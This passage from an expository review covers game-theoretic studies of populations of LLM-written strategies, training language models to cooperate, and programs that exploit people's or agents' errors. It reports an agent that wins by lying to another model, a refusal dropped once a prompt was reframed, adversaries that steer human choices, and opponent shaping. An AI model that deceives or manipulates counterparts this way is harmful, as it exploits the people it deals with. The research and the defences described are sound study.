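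He and Libgober also studied a centipede game, in which the total payoff grows by a fixed amount g with each pass, and a player who passes loses ℓ if the opponent takes at the next move. Some agents wrongly assume that an opponent is equally likely to take at each of its moves. Because they expect the game to continue, they pass until the last move. When two correct agents meet, the first to move takes immediately and both earn nothing. When a correct agent meets a mistaken one, the correct agent keeps passing until near the end, so mistaken agents earn more against correct agents than correct agents earn against each other.

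Correct agents earn more against mistaken agents than mistaken agents do among themselves, however, so neither type takes over. In a game with K moves, the mistaken agents' stable share is

1 − ℓ / (g(K − 2)).

With g = 1 and ℓ = 1.5, this share is 62.5 per cent in a six-move game and 81 per cent in a ten-move game. The formula applies when passing is profitable enough for the share to exceed one half, and when players settle on the equilibrium in which they pass as much as possible. In another equilibrium, mistaken agents always take immediately, never see what would happen if they passed, and earn no more than correct agents.

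The mistake is useful because both players gain if they keep passing for long enough. In a variant called the dollar game, a player gets nothing whenever the other takes. In this game, correct agents earn more than mistaken ones whatever each type's share of the population, even in the equilibrium where players pass most.

### Opponents that cannot adapt

An error works as a commitment only if it changes what the opponent does, which in He and Libgober's model requires the opponent to know which type it is facing. If the two firms could not recognise each other's type, a correct firm would produce 4 units whether or not its rival was mistaken. A rare mistaken firm would then produce about 5.3 units and earn 14.2, less than the 16 that correct firms earn. He and Libgober show more generally that when agents can never tell the types apart, know how others play on average and always face the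 same game, agents with a wrong model cannot earn more than those with the correct one. Both types face the same mix of opponents, and those with the correct model already best-respond to it.

Couto and colleagues' players never see each other's β, but they stay together long enough to react to each other's behaviour. If players in the snowdrift game instead met a new partner every round and could respond only to the population's average behaviour, cooperation in a population with a β of 15 would settle at about 27 per cent. A newcomer with a β of 5 would get an average payoff of 0.385, slightly less than the others' 0.394, because it would make more mistakes and nobody would adjust to them. Robalino and Robson's better learners are protected in the same way, since they also keep meeting new opponents.

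Even when partners keep changing, a whole population can commit itself if another population adapts to it. Jost and Li (2018), in *Learning, evolution and population dynamics*, simulated 400 buyers and 400 sellers who meet at random. Each names a number from 0 to 50, and they trade if the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer gains 50 minus its own number, and the seller gains the number it named. Any number can be an equilibrium if both sides name it, but low numbers favour buyers and high ones favour sellers.

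Populations with simpler strategies tended to do better because they settled sooner on a number that suited them, which the other side then had to accept. For example, a strategy that chose its number according to the last offer it had received beat one that used the last two, because it had only 51 responses to learn rather than 2,601 and settled while the other was still learning. But simplicity was not enough by itself. Copying the last opponent's number did badly compared with averaging several offers, because it kept passing on random fluctuations.

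Fast adaptation was therefore an advantage in this game, unlike in Hilbe and colleagues' simulation of extortion, where the hosts benefited from adapting slowly. The results differ because Jost and Li's populations begin with random offers, which lets the first population to settle profit while the other is still adapting.

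## Populations of strategies written by language models

In most populations described so far, researchers chose the strategies or let random mutation produce them. Language models can write strategies too, and if many people let a model act for them, those strategies will compete. Researchers have started to simulate such populations, mostly with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Three attitudes, twelve agents

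Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies instead of choosing one move at a time. Models that chose move by move had often missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying them. The method has four steps:

1. Ask a model to describe 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in words.
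2. Have ChatGPT-4o turn each description into a program.
3. Create 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, an agent draws one of the 25 programs for its attitude at random.
4. Let all the agents play each other for 1,000 rounds per match, then apply one step of a Moran process, with total payoff as fitness. Repeat until all 12 agents have the same attitude.

In half of the simulations, every move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping to the opposite one.

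Willis and colleagues used three kinds of prompt. The default prompt described the game, and the "refine" prompt also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The "prose" prompt first presented a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as trade talks. An early version of the prose prompt described academics who could hide findings from a colleague, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for them. It complied once the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.

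If attitude had no effect on payoffs, each attitude would take over a share of populations equal to its starting share of agents. This baseline is 33 per cent in balanced populations, which start with four agents of each attitude. Without noise, aggressive agents took over only 4 to 19 per cent of those populations, depending on the model and prompt. They usually defected first and then got stuck in mutual defection. Most cooperative and neutral strategies resembled tit-for-tat and cooperated with each other almost all the time.

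Other populations started with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. With ChatGPT-4o's default strategies, aggressive agents took over in 66 per cent of these populations, almost the same as their starting share of 67 per cent. The two figures are close because all three attitudes averaged 1.94 points a round in the starting mix, so selection at first favoured none of them. Aggressive agents averaged 1.81 points against each other, while cooperative and neutral agents got only 1.55 against them. Cooperative and neutral agents made up the difference by earning about 3 points among themselves, while aggressive agents got only 2.09 to 2.26 from them.

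### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the simulations with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. A second study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), did the same with four Chinese models. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over when the models wrote strategies from the default prompt.

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at start | Same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at start | Same, with noise |
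|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting share* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
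| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |

Without noise, aggressive agents did badly in balanced populations, taking over at most 27 per cent of runs across all three prompts and all eight newer models. The two papers also count the combinations of model and prompt in which "cooperative" was the most common winner. There were ten of 12 for the first four models and six of 12 for the Chinese ones. This count means little, because cooperative and neutral strategies behave so similarly that chance largely decides which label wins. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model turn about a tenth of the Chinese models' descriptions into code, their count rose from six to nine, while the aggressive share moved by at most 4 percentage points.

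That check matters because the coding step differs between the studies. Willis and colleagues used a single model to code all the strategies. In the first 2026 study, each company's own model coded its strategies, so the results reflect both the model's ideas and its programming skill. The second 2026 study again used a single model, GPT-5.4 Mini.

The 500 runs also reuse the same 75 programs for each model and prompt, so the results are precise about how those programs compete, but a new set from the same model might behave differently.

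### What noise does

Noise raised the aggressive share in every balanced population of the newer models. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise disguises aggression: a defection might be an accident, so other players hesitate to retaliate. Their own payoff figures point to a simpler explanation. With the refine prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies give these average payoffs in a balanced population:

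| | Aggressive | Neutral | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 2.04 | 2.39 | 2.51 |
| With noise | 2.03 | 2.12 | 2.06 |

Noise hardly changed what aggressive agents earned, but it damaged cooperation among the others, as it does between two tit-for-tat players. Aggressive agents still earned the least, yet they took over the population in 37 per cent of runs, compared with 16 per cent without noise. When payoffs are this close, chance decides most runs, and each attitude wins about as often as its starting share would predict. With only 100 runs, 37 per cent is not clearly different from the aggressive agents' starting share of 33 per cent.

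Most of the increases in the first 2026 study fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise from 2 to 24 per cent is large, but aggressive agents still won less often than their starting share. Of that study's 12 combinations of model and prompt, only Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt ended clearly above a third, at 40 per cent. When aggressive agents started with two-thirds of the population, three combinations exceeded that share, at 70, 73 and 77 per cent, all with Gemini models. (The paper's text counts only two.)

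Noise gave aggressive agents an advantage with some of the Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's aggressive agents took over 42 per cent of balanced populations, and Qwen3-Max's took over 44 per cent. Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated in noise-free matches. They may have done well under noise because Qwen's cooperative strategies seldom forgive, so one accident could end cooperation for the rest of a match.

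Zúñiga Bolívar groups Qwen with Kimi as resistant to aggressive takeover and DeepSeek with GLM as prone to it. This grouping is correct without noise, but with noise and the default prompt, Qwen was the most prone of the four. A ranking from error-free play could therefore mislead someone choosing a model for a setting where errors happen.

The label "aggressive" can also be misleading. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 refined its strategies, aggressive takeovers from a two-thirds start rose from 12 to 59 per cent without noise, but the aggressive strategies became much more cooperative. Two of them averaged 2.43 points a round with each other, up from 1.00 before refinement. When each final population is weighted by how often it occurred, agents averaged roughly 2.7 points a round both before and after refinement.

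### Hundreds of agents in larger groups

Exploitation did much better in a later study. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had six models write 512 "exploitative" and 512 "collective" strategies each, for three games played in groups over 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 point or contributes it. The contributions double, and everyone gets an equal share.
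- In the collective risk game, everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a resource lightly or heavily. If everyone harvests heavily even once, it is gone.

A population of 512 simulated users started evenly split among the 12 combinations of model and attitude. In each generation, they played in random groups of four or 64. The 64 highest earners kept their strategies, while the others copied the model and attitude of successful users, with a 10 per cent chance of a random change. A run ended after 200 generations, or earlier if one combination reached 75 per cent of the population.

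In the public goods game, exploitative strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most common at the end of all 100 runs, whatever the group size. In the collective risk game with groups of four, they won half the runs and exploitative strategies written by GPT-5 Mini won the rest. With groups of 64, Claude Haiku's strategies won every run. Collective strategies did best only in the common pool game with groups of four, where they won every run, and most of the winners were written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. With groups of 64, exploitative strategies won every run of that game too, and the final populations achieved only 5 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation.

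These wins are less complete than a takeover in a Moran process. With groups of four, no combination reached 75 per cent, so the winner was the most common one after 200 generations.

Willis and colleagues also tested each model separately and concluded that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes when users put their own gain first, but the evidence is mixed. The comparison is largely between newer reasoning models and two older models without reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Mistral wrote nearly the same strategies whether the researchers asked for exploitative or collective ones, so its exploitative groups may have done comparatively well only because it failed to follow the instruction. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did best in the public goods game even when every user asked for exploitation. When every user asked for collective strategies in the common pool game, only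 Claude Haiku achieved the best possible result at all group sizes.

Some of the bad outcomes came from misjudgement. In the collective risk game, GPT-5 Mini often wrote strategies that assumed players would contribute on a schedule, such as even-numbered players contributing in even rounds. The prompt had ruled this out, since players could not communicate. The strategies then punished other players for not following a schedule those players knew nothing about.

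### Why the results conflict

The simulations with 12 agents mostly favoured cooperation, while those with hundreds mostly favoured exploitation. Zúñiga Bolívar does not settle on a cause, but differences between the games probably matter more than the age of the models.

Defecting to punish a defector harms no one else in a two-player game, but in a group it also harms the players who cooperated. Exploitation is also harder to deter in a larger group. Each point contributed to the public goods game returns half a point to its contributor in a group of four, but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. Matches of 20 rounds leave little time to recover from a bad start, unlike matches of 1,000 rounds.

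Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators. If half the population is collective, about one in 16 randomly drawn groups of four contains only collective players, who then do very well in the common pool game, while a group of 64 almost never does. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, likewise found that outcomes in a coordination task change with group size in unexpected, nonlinear ways. City St George's reports that they consider testing a single group size insufficient.

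Strategies written by all six models also competed in one population, so the most effective exploiter from any model could spread, whereas in the simulations with 12 agents an aggressive strategy met only strategies written by the same model.

Rankings of companies also conflict. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found Google's Gemini models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative in evolutionary tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma without assigned attitudes. The 2026 results match this only loosely, though Zúñiga Bolívar sees it as support for them. In balanced populations with the default prompt and no noise, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini had the same rate of aggressive takeovers, 2 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most aggressive of the four models only with the prose prompt, or with the refine prompt when there was noise.

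Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used the donor game, where a player gives up resources so that another gains more. Players could see how a partner had recently treated others, so cooperation depended on reputation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that OpenAI's models have since become more cooperative, because GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma. But the game must account for part of the difference, because GPT-4o, which came last in the donor game, wrote strategies that sustained cooperation in the 2025 prisoner's dilemma study.

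### Training models to cooperate without being exploited

Prompts are a weak way to control how agents treat each other, so some researchers train the models instead. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played copies of itself in three two-player games, with each copy learning to raise its own score. Every model became greedy in every game, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the models had started out partly cooperative.

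The most complex game was Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins, and each holds a private rock, paper or scissors card. The player with the winning card values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they split the coins in proportion to their requests. If they are honest and always give all the coins to the player who values them more, each averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5.

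Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. Reinforcement learning makes an action likelier if it turns out better than expected, and the size of that difference is its advantage. The method replaces an agent's own advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

A₁(t) + βγ·A₂(t)·Σ γ^(t−k)·A₁(k),

where A₂(t) is the other player's advantage and the sum runs over the earlier rounds k. β sets the strength of the new term, and γ gives recent rounds more weight.

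Suppose β and γ are both 1, and if the agent retaliates, it would lose 0.5 and the other player would lose 3. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to −2, the total is −0.5 + (−3) × (−2) = 5.5, so training makes retaliation more likely. If they add up to 2, the total is −6.5, and training makes retaliation less likely. The agent therefore learns to help players who have treated it well and punish those who have not, without anyone programming it to play tit-for-tat.

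The table gives average points in Trust-and-Split. The "cooperative" agents learned to maximise the two players' combined score, and the "greedy" agents learned to maximise only their own.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |

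The trained agents lost little to greedy ones, although they took some advantage of partners who always cooperated. A harder test was to train a new agent to exploit a fixed opponent, as researchers had done with KataGo. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to reason only briefly, the new agent succeeded partly by lying. For example, it claimed that scissors beats rock, and the model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no better strategy than cooperating.

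The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed output. The tests covered only two-player games, not the problem of punishing one member of a large group. Training also requires the other player's rewards, which competing companies would have to share or simulate.

### Equilibrium without special training

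Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, objects that independent developers will never all adopt the same training. Kang argues that they may not have to, because agents that learn from what they see will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium.

The proof concerns agents that keep a list of strategies the opponent might be using and update the probability of each one after every move. Such an agent then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays a best response to it. Kang considers this a better description of language models than exact optimisation, because their output is partly random. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, drawing a single strategy loses at most

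1 − Σ p²

compared with the best response to the whole list, where p is the probability of each strategy. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 90 per cent and another 10, the loss is at most 0.18. At 99 and 1 per cent, it is at most 0.02. As the agent becomes surer of its opponent, its play therefore approaches a best response. If all players learn this way, their play approaches an equilibrium of the rest of the game.

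The result depends on strong assumptions. The game must go on forever, and it can't belong to a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. The opponent's true strategy must be on the agent's list, and play must eventually rule out every listed strategy that would call for a different response. Ganzfried showed with poker models that an agent whose list lacks the true strategy can become confident in a wrong one. Zhang and Sarkar's experiments suggest that language models are often poor at inferring an opponent's strategy from its moves.

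Kang tested the argument with Qwen 3.5-27B playing against itself in five games, and reports that the results matched the theory. But the test made the assumptions easy to satisfy. The model identified the opponent's strategy from a short list designed so that wrong answers would contradict some observed move, and separate simulations then computed the best reply. The strategies were also deterministic. If a move could flip by accident, a single flip would seem to rule out the true strategy too, unless the agent allowed for errors.

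Even if the assumptions hold, agents can reach equilibrium without cooperating. Defecting forever is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the greedy agents in Piche and colleagues' experiments had reached it. Kang shows that agents that predict only the opponent's next move settle into an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Agents need to plan further ahead to sustain cooperation, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the many equilibria they will reach, or how soon.

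### From 12 written strategies to deployed agents

The simulations with 12 agents have a practical advantage, because a developer can read and test a written strategy before anyone uses it. But their results do not carry over directly to large populations. With ChatGPT-4o's default strategies and eight aggressive agents out of 12, agents of every attitude at first earned the same. In a very large population that is also two-thirds aggressive, with the same payoffs, aggressive agents would earn 1.93 points a round and cooperative ones 2.03, so aggression would die out under the replicator equation. The results differ because no agent plays itself, so in a group of 12 an aggressive agent meets seven aggressive opponents while a cooperative one meets eight.

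Selection in these simulations also acts only on attitudes. Each agent draws a new program for every match, so an unusually good program cannot spread. Real users would probably copy the particular agent that worked best for someone else, and developers would keep improving it.

The errors are also unrealistic. A 10 per cent chance of flipping a move produces random errors, but GPT-5 Mini's imaginary rotas and GPT-OSS-120B's belief that scissors beats rock are systematic mistakes. Opponents can learn to exploit systematic mistakes, especially when agents can talk to each other, as the written strategies cannot.

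The number of users who will ask for aggressive agents is also unknown. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies, starting with eight aggressive agents instead of four raised the rate of aggressive takeovers from 2 to 12 per cent without noise, and from 24 to 60 per cent with it. A forecast for deployed agents would therefore need realistic figures for both the demand for aggression and the rate of errors. In these studies, the researchers chose both figures themselves.

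## Programs that exploit people's errors, and defences against them

An agent can use a model of another player's errors in several ways. In Safe or Risky, an agent that expects its opponent to make a mistake one time in ten can protect itself by playing Safe. In Overcooked, an agent that recognises a weak partner can adjust its cooking to help. Poker programs use such models to win money, and a program that sells to people or negotiates with them could do the same.

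### Adversaries trained on human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steer people's choices. Training such a program directly on people would take far too many trials, so they used a substitute:

1. Train a neural network on records of people doing an ordinary version of a task, until it can predict their next choice.
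2. Train an adversary by reinforcement learning against this simulated person.
3. Let the adversary interact with real people. In two of the three tasks, the network also follows each person's choices and keeps the adversary informed.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose one of two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice paid off. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards in total to each square, so neither was better overall. The 157 participants nevertheless chose the adversary's target square 70 per cent of the time.

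The adversary placed rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. For example, some people tried the other square once and went back to the target if they got nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

The attack depended on a good model of the learner. An adversary trained to exploit a standard learning algorithm got simulated people to choose the target 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the adversary trained on human data.

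In the second task, people pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and received no information about the person. It placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but kept them spread out so that people would not become alert. The average number of errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7.

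The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could give any part of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled this amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries with the same model of human behaviour. One maximised its own earnings. It returned generous amounts at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. The other minimised the difference between the two players' total earnings. If a person gave 10 units, it typically returned about a third of the tripled 30, which left both players with 20.

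In tests with people, the selfish adversary earned significantly more than the fair one, and the fair one left a significantly smaller gap between its earnings and the person's. They treated people differently because they had different objectives, not because one had a better model of people. The tasks were short and the stakes tiny, so the success rates are weak evidence about larger decisions. But a company with millions of customers could train on the choices of far more people than the 484 used for the first model.

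### Beating a known bias

A program that already knows its opponent's bias needs much less data. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) consider repeated zero-sum games like rock-paper-scissors in which only the opponent knows the rules. The program sees the opponent's moves but never learns who won a round.

One of their opponents commits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event which has not happened for a while is due. It always plays a move that beats the program's least-used move. In rock-paper-scissors, the program can exploit this as follows:

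1. In rounds 1 to 3, it plays rock, paper and scissors. By round 3, scissors is the only move it hasn't used, so the opponent plays rock. The program records that rock beats scissors.
2. In rounds 4 to 6, it plays paper, scissors and rock. By round 6, rock is the least-used move, so the opponent plays paper. The program records that paper beats rock.
3. In rounds 7 and 8, it plays rock and paper, which makes scissors the least-used move again.
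4. In round 9, the opponent plays rock to beat the scissors it expects, and the program wins with paper. Scissors is still the least-used move, so the same thing happens in every later round.

In a 1,000-round match, the program wins at least the last 992 rounds. A similar method works against an opponent that repeats a move after a win and otherwise switches to the next move in a fixed order. With three moves to choose from, the program wins all but at most 13 rounds.

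A program can predict every move correctly and still lose if it has some of the rules wrong. In Blum and Dutz's example with six moves, such a program calculates that it will win every round, but it loses two rounds in three and ties the rest.

Some biases also give the program no useful information. An opponent who always plays the same move, for example, never reveals what would beat that move. If the program does not know which bias the opponent has, it may be unable to find out. An opponent who always plays the best reply to the program's last move behaves exactly like one who always plays the worst reply in a version of the game with wins and losses reversed.

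All these opponents follow their rules perfectly and never learn, whereas a person who kept losing to paper would presumably stop playing rock.

### Extortion and refusal

People may also resist exploitation when giving in would earn them more. An extortioner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma makes sure it gains more than its opponent from any cooperation, but the opponent still earns most by cooperating every time. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested whether people would accept this. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous, without knowing that their opponent was a program. Relative to mutual defection, the stronger extortioner gained three times as much as the student.

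Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with the extortioners and 68 per cent with the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner did not cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program. The extortioners outscored their human opponents but earned only 19 to 21 cents a round, while the generous programs earned about 24.

With the stronger extortioner, each 10-point drop in a student's cooperation rate lowered the student's earnings by 1.1 cents a round and the program's by 2.9. A player who cared only about money would therefore not refuse to cooperate. But anyone choosing a program by its earnings would have picked a generous one, so a reputation for refusing can protect people from extortion. These students got no such protection, because the programs never changed their strategies. More than half of the students also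 said that equality had influenced their decisions, so refusing may have been rational for them if they valued a fair result.

Refusal works less well against an exploiter that has another reason to continue. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes games in which people could win a €10 bonus for finishing ahead. Extortionate players did not become more cooperative when their partners retaliated, and the bonus more than made up for what they lost. Having more power can also help an extortioner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners, who could be replaced. The powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not and 16.1 for the extortioners' partners.

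People also resist less when they know their opponent is a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, using the stronger extortioner and the more generous of the two generous programs. They told half the students that the opponent was a computer. Matches lasted 60 or 500 rounds.

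When students did not know, the generous program earned more in both the 60-round and 500-round games. When they knew, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated with the extortioner in 56 per cent of the first 100 rounds and 76 per cent of the last 100. The extortioner's rule implies that these students averaged about 1.65 points a round.

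Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. If so, requiring AI systems to identify themselves might have the side effect of making people easier to extort in long relationships with, for example, a pricing program or an automated negotiator. The program in the experiment only chose between two moves, though, and people may react differently to one that talks.

### Steering how another agent learns

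An extortioner follows a fixed rule and waits for its opponent to adapt. Opponent shaping is a group of methods for training an agent to influence that adaptation. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters, θ₁, to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats the other player's parameters, θ₂, as fixed. LOLA, a method from 2018, instead raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the other player's next learning step will make. This change depends on how the first agent plays. Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues used to train language models to cooperate, is a simpler method of the same kind.

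LOLA assumes that the agent knows how its opponent learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, avoid this assumption with a method called ShapeLLM. They trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, against each other in a series of five 20-round matches. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its parameters after every match to raise its score in that match. The other, the shaper, updated only after the whole series to raise its total score, so it could benefit from giving up points early if this made the learner easier to exploit later. The shaper received only the last moves and a running count of past results.

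The table shows average points per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner paired with a shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner scored far less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed by always defecting. Even an extortioner cannot force an opponent below that score. In matching pennies, the learner could have averaged 0 by tossing a coin, but it lost almost every round.

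The same method helped the learner in the stag hunt, where two ordinary learners reached the best result in only one run out of ten. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried giving the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and its partner then averaged 2.86 points instead of 1. As in the trust game, whether the partner gained or lost depended on the shaper's objective.

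The tests used one small model, which could not send messages, and the learner kept training on its matches with the shaper. This attack does not work on a model whose parameters stay fixed, though such a model may still adapt within a conversation. An AI negotiator that keeps training on its own deals would be more vulnerable, because a regular trading partner could gradually teach it to accept bad terms.

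### Whether language models recognise people's limits

A model that reasons about a person, whether to help or exploit them, has to judge how that person thinks. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) found that language models can use a description of an opponent's depth of reasoning well but often fail to infer that depth from past actions. The four models tested inferred it best in a game where players request money and get a bonus for requesting slightly less than the other player, and worst in a bargaining game. In an auction where both bidders pay, they chose the right action in only 10 to 18 per cent of trials, though they were usually within one level. In two of the four games, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with past actions than with a description of the opponent.

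When the opponent did not reason about others at all, the models often predicted its action correctly but then chose an action several steps of reasoning too deep. This error matters especially for dealing with people. All four models were more accurate in trials where they spelled out what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 40 per cent in those trials and 19 per cent in the rest. This doesn't prove that spelling it out helps, since the models may have done so more often in easier trials.

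Earlier models also predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. They compared the predictions with people's real choices in 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the option with the higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for people were.

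The evidence on newer models is indirect. In the guessing game, models from 2025 still overestimated how far people reason. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models make more human-like choices in tasks about preferences but often answer rationally in tasks about beliefs. But these tasks measured the models' own choices, which may differ from what the models expect of people. So the 2024 error may have shrunk but not disappeared.

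An AI adviser that overestimates how rational its clients are may not explain a risk that they are likely to misjudge. Correcting this overestimate would make it a better adviser, but would also make a similar model better at manipulating customers. Developers can already correct much of the overestimate with data. Liu and colleagues mention that other researchers predicted people's choices much better by training a language model on the same set of gambles.

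### Noticing that an opponent doesn't fit

A player that cannot reason as deeply as its opponent may still notice that something is wrong. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) bases a defence on this idea and illustrates the problem with a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver part of 1 unit, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

The receiver assumes that the sender is one of a few simple types. Selfish senders start with low offers and raise them after a refusal, so the receiver does better by refusing at first. A random sender ignores refusals, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers. A sender that reasons one step deeper can exploit this by making a high first offer, which a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, and then switching to low ones. The receiver takes it for a random sender and accepts the low offers.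 In simulations, the deceptive sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

Further offers do not correct the mistake, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any series of offers. The receiver compares only the types on its list, and the random sender remains the best match. In Ganzfried's example, an agent grows confident in a false model of a rock-paper-scissors player for the same reason.

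The proposed defence also checks whether the observed behaviour is typical of the types on the list. A random sender offers 0.2 or less in three rounds out of 11 on average, so it would make 11 such offers in a row in about one in 1.6 million matches. A receiver that detects this can stop relying on its model and switch to a defensive policy, such as leaving the game even at a loss, without understanding the trick. Alon and colleagues report that the defence reduced exploitation and made results more equal, both in this game and in a zero-sum one.

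A deceiver that knows about the check can adjust its behaviour to pass, but doing so limits how much it can take. If the check is too sensitive, the receiver mistakes honest offers for deceptive ones and refuses them. The method would suit an assistant that handles a person's purchases. The assistant could compare a seller's offers with those of ordinary sellers and alert its owner when they don't fit the usual pattern.

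### Limits on the exploiter

Designers can also restrict what an agent tries to achieve. The safe exploitation limits used in poker protect only the agent from losses, so they do not help its opponent. An objective that includes the other person's interests can work, as the fair adversary showed, but its exact form matters. That adversary's reward depended only on the gap between the players' earnings, so it was the same whether both earned 20 units or both earned 30. Both outcomes were possible because, when a person hands over I units and I is at least 5, an equal division leaves each player with 10 + I. A designer who also wants people to do well has to include their earnings in the objective.

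Rules about what a program may offer are easier to get around. The adversary in the two-square task obeyed its rule by assigning 25 rewards to each square, so an auditor who checked only the totals would have found nothing wrong. To detect the manipulation, the auditor would have had to compare the timing of the rewards with the person's choices.

Restricting access to behavioural data would make such programs less effective, since the adversary trained on the wrong kind of learner had little influence on simulated people. But protecting only the user's own data is not enough, because the adversary in the key-pressing task caused extra errors by using patterns it had learned from other people.

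Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes how businesses exploited people's predictable biases long before they could train programs to do so. The European Union's AI Act now bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A program that takes a few cents from each of a million customers might not cause enough harm to be banned.

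Customers are also better protected if they lose little by refusing. The students facing an extortioner had no other partner, so refusing meant giving up most of their own earnings. A customer who can easily switch to another seller loses much less, and the seller still loses the sale.
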